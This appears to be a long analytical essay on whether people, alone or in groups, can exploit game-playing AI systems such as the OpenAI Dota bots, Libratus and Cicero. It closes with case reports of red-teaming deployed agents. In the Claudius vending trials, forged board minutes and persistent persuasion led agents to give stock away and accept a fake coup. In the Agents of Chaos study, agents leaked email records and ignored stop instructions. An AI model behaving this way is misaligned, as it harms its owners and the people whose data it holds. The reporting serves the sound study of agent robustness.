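*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to steal the flag from the other's base and carry it home. A team scores only if its own flag is at its base when the stolen one arrives. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base. The team with more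 captures after five minutes wins.

Thirty agents learned together over about 450,000 games, playing as teammates and opponents in teams of two. Each game used a new computer-generated map. Each agent worked from an image like the one a player sees on screen and could not send messages to its teammate.

Jaderberg and colleagues then held tournaments with 40 people who had played similar games. On average, two people captured 16 fewer flags a game than two agents, and no pair of people beat a pair of agents. But the people had little chance to coordinate, because they played seven games each, with randomly chosen teammates, and were not allowed to talk.

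In a separate test, people had more time and could talk to each other. Two professional games testers played as a team against two agents on a single, particularly complex map that the agents had never trained on. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently. They played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, drew maps of those routes, and talked throughout to coordinate flag captures that avoided them.

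Six hours allows at most 72 games, whereas the agents' 450,000 games amount to more than four years of play. The testers' plan also made the agents' advantage in close combat matter less. Agents hit their target with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and responded to a newly visible opponent in about half the time. Players who stay off the agents' usual routes presumably meet them less often.

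The testers did much worse when the map changed every game, winning only 25% of games and drawing 6.3% even after twelve hours of practice. Their charts of the agents' routes were useless on a new map. The agents still played by the same fixed rules, but the testers could no longer use what they had learned to make a plan that worked every time.

This comparison is unusually informative because the people and the type of agent stayed the same. However, the fixed map may have been harder than usual for the agents, so variety may not explain the whole difference. The percentages also fit a test of just 16 games, with four wins and one draw. If the testers played only 16 games, their true win rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

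The paper's main text reports only the 25% result; the consistent wins are in the supplement. A reader of the main text alone could conclude that people had largely failed to exploit the agents.

Even 25% was much better than the tournament pairs had managed. But the testers had more practice, could talk and were professionals, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from teamwork. Measuring that would have required a comparison with an equally practised pair who could not communicate.

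### The first Dota 2 bot

Dota 2 is normally a game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero with special abilities and earns gold to buy items. Computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* march towards the enemy base along three paths, or *lanes*, which are lined with defensive towers. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes.

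OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played the one-on-one version of the game and learned mostly by self-play. In August 2017 it beat several of the world's best players. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports wins of 10–0 over Arteezy and 6–0 over Sumail, who called the bot unbeatable.

OpenAI also set up the bot at The International, the game's annual world championship, and let people try to beat it by any means. They played over 1,000 games and found three types of exploit:

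- **Distracting the creeps.** The player lured the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared, until dozens of them were chasing the player around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell.
- **Buying speed.** The player bought two items that gave a large speed advantage at the start, killed the bot's hero early and used the head start to kill it again.
- **Attacking at once.** The player landed three to five powerful attacks in quick succession at the very start of the game.

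OpenAI notes that the immediate attack takes a lot of skill, but several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it, while Arteezy, rated 10,000, had lost every game. Arteezy and Sumail had played only a few games against the bot, whereas a crowd tried many more ideas over a thousand attempts.

OpenAI had already repaired a similar weakness that week. A professional player, Pajkatt, had beaten the bot by buying a healing item unusually early, a tactic absent from its training. OpenAI fixed this by adding the purchase to the options in the bot's training games. OpenAI expected the same approach to work for the three new exploits, but thought a bot for the five-player game would need to handle strange situations it had never encountered.

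### OpenAI Five against professional teams

OpenAI Five played Dota 2 using five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. They randomised the heroes and the items the heroes bought to prepare the system for varied opponents. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and relied on hand-written rules for some tasks, such as buying items.

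In August 2018, OpenAI Five won three games against strong teams and lost five. The wins all took less than 25 minutes, and the losses all took more than 35. Berner and colleagues say that early in training the system favoured large group fights over gathering resources for later. It could win quickly if it gained an early advantage, but if its opponents avoided fighting at first, it fell far behind and could not recover.

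One of the losses is easier to explain, because OpenAI (2018) had let the audience choose the system's heroes and the audience deliberately picked a bad combination. Before play began, the system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. It had already beaten the same opponents twice that day, so the loss shows how much the result depended on the choice of heroes.

The system lost two more games at The International. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. It had trained for only six days under a new rule about how items reach the heroes. OpenAI did not blame the rule change and thought the system needed more training and bug fixes.

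The system then improved a great deal. Between October 2018 and April 2019, it won all 12 games that Berner and colleagues list against professional teams, including two against OG, the reigning world champions. But none of those teams played it more than four times. Irpan's blog post about the OG match quotes N0tail, an OG player, who predicted that his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games. OpenAI never tested this prediction, but it gave the public a chance to look for weaknesses.

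### The public tries to beat OpenAI Five

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five in an online event called the Arena. OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to find out how exploitable the system was, since clever strategies had beaten its one-on-one bot. Over about 78 hours, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. The system won 7,215 of them (99.4%), and 29 teams won the other 42.

That win rate includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, some right after choosing heroes. Excluding them raises the system's loss rate from 0.6% to 1.0%, or 42 losses in 4,117 completed games. The higher figure probably overstates the system's weakness, because people often quit when they were losing. Its average performance was excellent by either measure.

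But the average team played only 2.3 games, which is little time to find a weakness and learn to exploit it. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that people needed 459 games to get their first win. The 115 players on winning teams had an average rating of 6,500, so most of them were very strong.

Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, and one of those teams won ten. Reports of the other repeat winners are inconsistent. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams won three in a row. Those four teams would then have 19 wins, and the other 25 must have won at least once each, which makes at least 44 wins instead of 42. Apart from the team with ten wins, 28 teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once.

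The team with ten wins provides the best evidence of an exploit. According to the news site ONE Esports, it won all ten games in a row using the same strategy. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row less than once in a thousand tries, so the streak was probably not luck.

The team used *split-pushing*, in which players advance along a lane and attack buildings while avoiding group fights. They also killed the system's creeps before these reached the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so this helped protect the base while the players were away. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and destroyed the Ancient quickly because the system was slow to defend it.

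Berner and colleagues say that even the final version relied heavily on large group fights, which split-pushing avoids. The strategy therefore resembles the approach that had worked against much earlier versions. Further training had made the system much stronger on average but plausibly had not removed this weakness entirely. The evidence for this explanation is a short news report and a general description of the system's style. A stronger test would have been for other teams to copy the strategy against the same version.

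During the Arena, players discussed the system's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, so other teams might have been able to copy the winning team's strategy, but few teams won more than once. Either the strategy was hard to carry out or it did not spread widely before the event ended. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the community had catalogued the system's weaknesses but had not found the easy exploits that often work against hand-programmed bots.

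The bots probably did not change while the Arena was open. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning, so successful teams could repeat what had worked. The article gets the number of winning teams wrong, so it is a weaker source for this detail. Berner and colleagues say that training ended on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed, but OpenAI could have been training a separate copy while the Arena version stayed fixed.

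A system can win 99.4% of its games and still lose ten in a row to one team. In the Arena, thousands of teams had a brief chance to find a weakness, which is very different from giving one strong team weeks to study the system. The results therefore leave N0tail's prediction open, though the ten wins are some evidence for it.

### A retrained version

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor but trained another version from scratch that year. The original had gone through more than twenty major changes during its ten months of training, and Berner and colleagues wanted to know how much time they had saved by not starting again after each one. The new version, called Rerun, used the final settings from the beginning. Its training took two months and about a fifth as much computing.

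Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five was therefore almost maximally exploitable, even though it had beaten the world champions and nearly every public team.

But Rerun's victories over OpenAI Five provide little evidence about what people could exploit. Rerun learned by playing against itself, so it probably won mainly by being better at Dota 2 in general. OpenAI had not trained it to resist the strategies from the Arena, and the victories do not show how it would perform against a team that split-pushed and avoided fights.

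### Libratus and the four professionals

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of heads-up (two-player) no-limit hold'em against four specialists: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. Each played the program separately over 20 days, and they cooperated only by sharing what they learned.

Brown and Sandholm, who created Libratus, say that its four human opponents worked closely together, coordinating which bet sizes each would try in order to look for weaknesses. They spent hours each day analysing the results with software and brought in outsiders to help. Every evening they received a record of all the day's hands, including the cards Libratus had folded, which opponents normally don't see.

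The rules allowed the professionals to coordinate except during a hand. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers paired the professionals and gave each one the cards that Libratus held against their partner. Partners who talked during a hand could have learned exactly what Libratus was holding, so the organisers kept one member of each pair in a private room.

The prize money gave the professionals both shared and competing interests. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and each player's share of the remaining $120,000 depended on how much better he did than the worst performer among the four. A professional who kept a useful discovery secret might have earned more. They cooperated closely anyway, although some may have held something back.

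Libratus won by 147 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) a hand, nearly three times the margin that a strong professional aims for. Over the whole match, it won about 17,640 big blinds. It also beat each of its four opponents individually.

### How Libratus repaired its weaknesses overnight

Libratus could calculate responses to unfamiliar bet sizes during a hand, but it did so mainly in the later betting rounds. In the early rounds, it usually rounded such bets to a size in its precomputed strategy. The professionals could look for sizes that it rounded badly, so Brown and Sandholm had Libratus use the professionals' bets to choose which sizes to add to the strategy overnight.

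The program considered each gap between neighbouring bet sizes in the first betting round. Call these sizes *A* and *B*, measured as fractions of the pot. Every time a professional made a bet *x* that fell between them, the gap's score increased by

min(*x* − *A*, *B* − *x*),

which is the distance from the bet to the nearer known size. Gaps scored highly if the professionals often bet far from any size the program knew. For each of the two highest-scoring gaps, Libratus added a new size:

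(*A* + *B* + 2*AB*) / (*A* + *B* + 2)

Suppose the program had computed responses to bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and a professional bet 0.7 of the pot. The score for the gap between those two sizes would rise by 0.2. If that score was one of the two highest at the end of the day, the program would add a bet of 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71 of the pot, and compute a response to it overnight.

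To compute the response, the program also had to account for other bet sizes the professionals might use. Otherwise it would have treated the new bet as one they made with every hand they might hold, and a player who made it only with strong hands could have exploited that assumption. Brown and Sandholm therefore included a familiar bet size in the calculation.

Libratus also tried a more targeted repair. Each night it prepared a response to the day's most common bet size, but used it only against a player who had bet exactly that size the last eight times in the same situation. The professionals changed their bet sizes almost every day, so the response was rarely useful. Filling the gaps worked better because each new size also helped against nearby bets. By the end of the match, Libratus was using strategies from the gap repairs in about half of all hands.

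The repairs required a supercomputer and could typically handle only three bet sizes a day. The professionals had chosen to play on 20 consecutive days, which gave Libratus as little time as possible for repairs. Libratus also randomly changed its bet sizes by up to 8% late in a hand, which made its play harder to study.

The match against Libratus is strong evidence that four experts could not find a large, lasting weakness under favourable conditions. But it does not show how much the overnight repairs contributed. Libratus might have won without them, since it also calculated responses during play. Measuring their effect would have required a second match against a version that was not repaired overnight.

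### Why Claudico makes a difficult comparison

Claudico, an earlier program from Brown and Sandholm's group, lost to professionals in 2015. One of its weaknesses came from a common technique that removes very unlikely actions from a program's strategy. These actions are often left over from an unfinished calculation, but removing them can make the program predictable.

Brown and Sandholm give an example with *limping*, which means calling instead of raising at the start of a hand. Suppose a program limps with 6% of its bad hands and 4% of its good ones. An opponent who sees it limp learns little about its cards. But if the program removes every action with a probability below 5%, it will limp only with bad hands, and the opponent can take advantage every time.

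The same technique can improve results against opponents that do not adapt. Brown and Sandholm tested a preliminary version of Libratus against a leading program from 2016. It lost by 8 mbb a hand without the technique and won by 18 mbb a hand with it. The margins of error were too large to be sure of the improvement, but a developer who looked only at such matches would have reason to keep the technique, even though it made the program easier to exploit.

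In its match with the professionals, Libratus used a safer version of the technique in the first two betting rounds. It removed an action only if the probability of taking that action was below 4% for every hand it might hold. In the limping example, the program would keep limping with both good and bad hands, because it limps with 6% of the bad ones.

Compared with Claudico, Libratus had a better way of removing unlikely actions and a much better way of responding to unfamiliar bets, so overnight repair alone does not explain why Libratus won and Claudico lost.

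### Comparing the matches

The main tests differed in several ways at once:

| Test | People | Practice | Communication | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, one map | 2 testers | 6 hours | During play | Fixed agents and map | People won consistently |
| Capture the Flag, changing maps | 2 testers | 12 hours | During play | Fixed agents, new map each game | People won 25% and drew 6.3% |
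| OpenAI Five Arena | 3,193 teams | 2.3 games per team on average | Within teams and online | Reportedly fixed | People won 42 of 7,257 games |
| Libratus | 4 professionals | 20 days, about 30,000 hands each | Between hands | Repaired every night | Libratus won by 147 mbb a hand |

Two people who studied one situation closely did better than almost all of the thousands of teams in the Arena. A large crowd makes more attempts, but most of its members may give up before they learn much. Like the Capture the Flag testers, the Arena's most successful team settled on a plan and repeated it against a target that probably did not change.

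The poker professionals lost despite having far more practice than the testers and better tools for analysis, so practice alone was not enough. Libratus may have been harder to exploit. Another possible reason is that luck makes a small advantage in poker hard to detect, whereas a player in Capture the Flag can see which way an agent runs. Libratus could also repair a gap before the professionals had confirmed that it was worth exploiting.

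The comparison within Capture the Flag is the best evidence that people benefit when the situation stays fixed. Libratus's win is consistent with this, but the games are too different to show whether changing maps protects a program as well as repairing it does. New maps make old plans less useful even if the agents' habits stay the same. Repairs change the program's responses but may leave other weaknesses, as happened when KataGo's developer trained it against successive attacks.

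None of these tests measures the value of coordination by itself. The Capture the Flag testers and the best Arena team had to act together during the game, while the poker professionals only needed to share what they found. To separate the effect of teamwork from the effects of skill and practice, researchers would have to give similar people the same time against the same system and let only some of them communicate.

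## Matches in games where opponents can form alliances

Libratus's opponents could share notes between hands, but in heads-up poker they could not act together at the table. This was part of the game's appeal as a benchmark. Brown and Sandholm say the two-player form prevents collusion. It also keeps a bad player's mistakes from making a mediocre player look good, so a match has a clear winner. In games with more players, people may be able to unite against an AI system. Whether they do depends on the rules, what they know about their opponents, and what they stand to gain.

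### Pluribus and the rule against collusion

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Thirteen professionals, each with at least $1 million in poker winnings, took turns filling the other five seats. Over 12 days and 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which Brown and Sandholm call a very high win rate for this form of poker.

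The standard error was 25 mbb after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. The result was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. They lost by 32 mbb on average, with a standard error of 15. The copies could not collude, because each played a fixed strategy and had no information about who its opponents were.

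The professionals were not allowed to collude either, since the rules of poker forbid it and Brown and Sandholm had asked them not to. Brown and Sandholm did not hide which player was Pluribus, and each person kept the same alias throughout, so everyone could study everyone else's habits. But the professionals did not know who was behind each alias and had agreed not to mention the experiment to anyone while it was running, which kept them from sharing what they learned, as Libratus's opponents had done.

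The professionals also had no financial reason to unite against Pluribus. Each earned 1 + 0.005*X* dollars a hand, where *X* was their win rate in mbb, limited to between −120 and 120. The total prize money was fixed at $50,000, and Brown and Sandholm adjusted the payments to cancel out whatever Pluribus won or lost, so the group would have earned the same even if Pluribus had lost every hand. One player could earn more by beating Pluribus, but only at the expense of the other professionals.

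Brown and Sandholm point out that Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. This evidence is limited because each professional played fewer than 4,000 hands on average, and the standard error for half the match would be about 35 mbb, enough to hide a moderate decline in its results.

Brown and Sandholm do not claim that Pluribus plays an equilibrium, since its self-play method is not guaranteed to find one with six players. They also doubt that an exact equilibrium would be the right goal, because the other players may follow a different one, as could happen in the three-player coin game. They therefore aimed to beat strong human players consistently.

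Collusion would undermine an equilibrium strategy too. In a note, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) raises the possibility that poker may have suited self-play because it offers few chances to cooperate. Colluders would create such chances. Two players who secretly show each other their cards each know four cards instead of two, and they can decide together who stays in the hand. Pluribus's results do not show how it would perform against colluders.

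### Cicero and opponents who did not know

In Diplomacy, forming alliances is part of the game. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins outright. Before each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs. They then all submit their orders at once and are free to break their promises. Two equally strong forces usually block each other, so players rarely get far unless other players' units support their attacks. The rules also allow six players to attack the seventh together.

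If nobody wins outright, a common scoring system gives each player

score = *C*² / (sum of every player's *C*²),

where *C* is the number of centres the player controls. A player with 10 centres whose six rivals have 4 each scores 100/196, or 51%. The average score is one seventh, or 14.3%.

Cicero is a Diplomacy program that negotiates in English, combining a language model with a planner that predicts what the other players will do. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 games of an online league in 2022, where it faced 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five.

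Players could not see each other's usernames during a game, and nobody told them that one of their opponents was an AI system. No in-game message suggested that anyone had noticed. One player said after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. Because of this anonymity, players could not single Cicero out for being a machine or easily use what they had learned about it in an earlier game.

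In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that they kept Cicero's identity secret because they wanted to see whether it could pass as human and expected players to treat a known bot differently. They had reason to expect this, since several players in earlier experiments without dialogue said they had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it, though they often failed.

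Cicero's six opponents could have gained by forming a coalition against it. They averaged 12.4% each, but if they had eliminated Cicero first, they would have averaged 16.7%, about a third more. Each would have had a reason to leave the attack to the others, though, since a unit sent against Cicero cannot defend its owner's territory.

Cicero's planner accounts for secret cooperation among its opponents by estimating which moves they are likely to make together, even when it has not seen their conversations. But it learned these patterns largely from records of human games in which no player was known to be an AI. A joint attack by all six opponents would probably fall outside its training distribution.

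### When players knew a bot was present

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament of Diplomacy without dialogue, with 62 human participants and 200 games. Players knew that each game had exactly one bot, but not which player it was. Four programs each played 50 games.

Two versions of a program called Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26%, with standard errors of 4 percentage points. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. A program trained purely by self-play averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Knowing that a bot was present did not stop people from losing to a good one, but they could not discuss which player it was and could cooperate only through their moves. To reduce the risk of collusion, the organisers also paid them by the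 hour instead of by results, which left them no financial reason to look for the bot.

SearchBot was an earlier program for the same version of the game. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) first entered it anonymously on a public website, as described in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. It averaged 26.6% over 116 games and ranked 17th of 901 players. Because opponents might learn to exploit it over time, the researchers also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 world championship, who knew they were playing SearchBot, to look for weaknesses.

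Each expert played alone against six copies of SearchBot. The experts averaged 5.7% over 35 games, below the break-even score of 14.3%. They averaged 22.5% against a simpler version that did not search ahead. Gray and colleagues conclude that expert humans could not exploit SearchBot.

However, a trained adversary scored at least 54% against the simpler version, more than twice the experts' score, which shows how much people can miss. SearchBot was too slow to train an adversary against directly, so Gray and colleagues trained one against a faster program that imitated it. That one scored at least 42% against the imitation, though they think SearchBot itself is almost certainly much harder to exploit. In both tests, a single attacker faced six copies of the target, so neither involved a coalition.

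### Did people target Cicero?

The later study *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how people treated Cicero in 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew that bots were present and guessed which players were bots. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or false.

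Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had the same chance. Comparing players who started with the same country gives stronger evidence. People playing Austria finished with an average of 1.0 supply centres, while copies of Cicero averaged 7.9. For Italy, the averages were almost equal.

It is unclear how well people recognised the bots. By the end of a game, their guesses had an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The F-score combines the share of bots they found with the share of their accusations that were correct. But in a game with three people and four bots, a person who accused every other player of being a bot would score 0.80 by the usual formula.

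People lied to Cicero a little under three times as often as they lied to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, or about 5.3%, compared with 45 of their messages to other people, or about 2.0%. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these counts as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent, which makes the difference look sixfold because people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people may have lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

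People did not appear to break promises to Cicero more often than promises to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare what players promised with the moves they made. It found broken commitments in 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other, but only about half the cases it flagged in a test were genuine.

People also trusted Cicero less. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, although by the software's count Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. They made a move they had not planned 21.1% of the time when another person suggested it, and 10.9% of the time when Cicero did. In a survey after the games, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AI players, compared with 31% for other players.

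These differences could help people form an alliance, but they do not show that people did. Wongkamjan and colleagues did not measure how often people attacked Cicero together. Every game had at least three copies of Cicero, so people never had the six-to-one advantage they would have against a single bot.

Cicero seems to win mainly through good tactics, so losing its allies might not have hurt it much in ordinary play. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. Copies that sent genuine information about their moves gained only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference well within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia made a difference of 2.8 centres.

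### Newer language models and games of hidden roles

Cicero had trouble persuading people, but its language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, so newer systems may not have the same difficulty. By 2026, language models with as few as 24 billion parameters could play complete games of Diplomacy, including the negotiations. This makes tests much easier to run, but when models fill all seven seats, the results show only how models behave toward each other.

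Researchers have also built language-model agents for Werewolf and Avalon, where some players secretly belong to an opposing side. Coalitions matter even more in Werewolf, because players vote on whom to eliminate. If a majority recognised the AI player, they could vote it out whichever side it was on. An agent's win rate against other models, or against people who do not know which player it is, would not measure this weakness.

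### What a high rank leaves open

The matches with human players differed in who knew about the AI system and what they could do about it:

| Match | People and AI players | Did people know which player was the AI? | Could people unite against it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | 5 people, 1 copy | Yes | No, collusion was forbidden | Pluribus won 48 mbb a hand |
| SearchBot, experts | 1 person, 6 copies | Yes | No, each played alone | The experts averaged 5.7% |
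| Diplodocus | 6 people, 1 copy | Only that there was one | Yes, but only through moves | Diplodocus averaged 26–27% |
| Cicero, league | 6 people, 1 copy | No | Yes | Cicero averaged 25.8% |
| Cicero, later study | 2–4 people, 3–5 copies | They guessed | Yes | Cicero won 20 of 24 games |

None of these matches pitted a single AI against several people who knew which player it was and were allowed to work together against it. The high ranks are therefore average-case results. They show how well the programs did against people who were mostly pursuing their own interests, so they don't show how badly a program could do against people who had agreed to defeat it.

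In Diplomacy, each player starts with only three or four units, so six opponents working together could probably eliminate even a perfect player. Losing to all six would reveal a weakness in Cicero only if a strong human in the same position would have survived longer or persuaded some of the attackers to change sides.

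## Case reports: deployed agents facing groups of people

Cicero's league opponents didn't know that one player was an AI, and the professionals who played against Pluribus had agreed not to collude. An agent that runs a shop or answers email has neither protection. The people around it know it is an AI, can talk to each other without it seeing, and may enjoy making it fail.

Several groups have attacked deployed agents and described what happened. Their accounts show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. Unlike in some red-team competitions, nobody counted every attempt. The accounts also rarely show what one determined person would have achieved alone.

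### A shop agent in a newsroom

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test Claudius, an AI shopkeeper that ran on its Claude models. Joanna Stern, who stocked the shelves, describes the three-week trial in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The shop was a cabinet and a fridge with a touch-screen kiosk. It had no sensors or locks, so Claudius depended on people to tell it what was happening. Claudius was instructed to make a profit. It ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

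At first, only a few staff could talk to Claudius, and it kept to its rules. Then the newspaper opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. In response, it announced a one-day free-for-all. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero.

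Around this time, Claudius also agreed to order wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5, all of which it gave away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either the limit failed or a person let the order through. The Wall Street Journal reports that Claudius was by then more than $1,000 in the red. The article's headline puts the loss at "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

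Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, the startup that built the shop, suggest that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its *context window*, the limited amount of text that a language model can take into account at once, filled up as the journalists kept talking to it. If so, the journalists were weakening the agent together even when they weren't cooperating. People who share one agent can each change the agent that the others face, unlike people who attack separate copies of a system.

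After a week, Anthropic replaced Claudius with a version that used a newer model and reported to a second AI agent, a "chief executive" called Seymour Cash. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Then Long returned with a document that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. Long also forged board minutes that named people in the Slack channel as directors and recorded a vote to suspend Seymour's powers and stop selling for profit.

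Seymour learned of the board's decision from Claudius, the agent it was supposed to supervise. It discussed the decision with Claudius and accepted the coup without confirming that the board was real, and everything was free again.

It is hard to tell how much teamwork contributed. Stern writes that people worked with Claudius in small groups and collectively tried to outsmart it. Barry made his demand after Long had talked the agent into a free-for-all, which may have helped him. But Stern doesn't describe a joint plan, and the second collapse depended largely on Long, who used forged documents and might have succeeded with nobody else in the channel.

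The agent's resistance weakened as more people joined the channel, but its history also got longer and the attacks more persistent, so any of these three changes could explain it. An Anthropic manager also told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions the company offers its users.

### The same agent in Anthropic's offices

Claudius had opened its first shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office earlier that year. As soon as employees could chat with it, they tried to make it misbehave. Anthropic reports that it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But employees talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

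Claudius also let many customers argue down prices it had already quoted them by citing discounts it had given others. They could do this without a plan, as long as they knew what someone else had received. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days.

Some of the losses had little to do with manipulation. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. Claudius had been quoting prices without research. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

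Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius got newer models, better tools and Seymour as its supervisor. Claudius ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a request.

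Seymour's contribution is less clear. After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But when Claudius asked permission to treat a customer leniently, Seymour said yes about eight times as often as no. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue too. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money in spite of Seymour.

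Anthropic says Seymour had many of its blind spots because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. In one case, an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance. Both agents missed that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and they were ready to go ahead until another employee told them.

The shop's finances also improved because employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts and the novelty of tricking Claudius was wearing off. Anthropic took the experiment to the newsroom partly to find new people who would try to trick it. The office profits therefore measure average-case performance with customers who had mostly stopped asking for bargains. In the newsroom, the second-phase setup was giving everything away within two weeks.

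Some attacks relied on an imaginary group. During a vote on what to call the new chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one name, and Claudius accepted the claim. After a further suggestion, it announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in. Long's forged minutes worked similarly. If an agent can't check who has agreed to what, one person can get some of the benefits of a coalition by inventing one.

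The newsroom was also an unusual site. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven of its agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. A dramatic failure in front of journalists was likely to get more attention than a machine that worked without incident, so the newsroom case is a poor guide to how these machines typically perform.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the vending-machine project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. One of them, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, did badly in ordinary trading. It had lost $13,000 by April 2026, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the shop as having no customers and still losing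 money fast.

Luna also had trouble with its staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. A shop can lose far more than Claudius did in the newsroom without anyone trying to trick it, so the size of a loss is weak evidence of whether an attack caused it.

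One of Luna's customers got a free sweatshirt by offering to make a video about the shop. When an NBC News reporter tried the same approach to get a candle, Luna refused, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Two attempts prove little, but they illustrate that sharing an exploit helps a group only if the exploit keeps working.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate attempt to break agents. The study used six agents with long-term memory, email, files, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could talk to it too. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to find weaknesses.

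The study reports eleven main cases and five more in which an attack failed. Some of the main cases aren't attacks. In one, the company hosting a model cut off the model's answers on politically sensitive subjects. In another, one agent helped a second download research papers.

The successful attacks did real damage within the test setup. One agent gave a stranger 124 email records and the full text of nine messages. The same agent wiped its own email setup to protect another stranger's secret, but the message was still on the email provider's server. Ten emails with large attachments disabled a mail server. Two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days after a researcher told them to.

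Small changes in approach could turn a failed attack into a successful one:

| Attacker's aim | What the agent refused | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Get private data | A request for a Social Security number | A request for the whole email that contained it |
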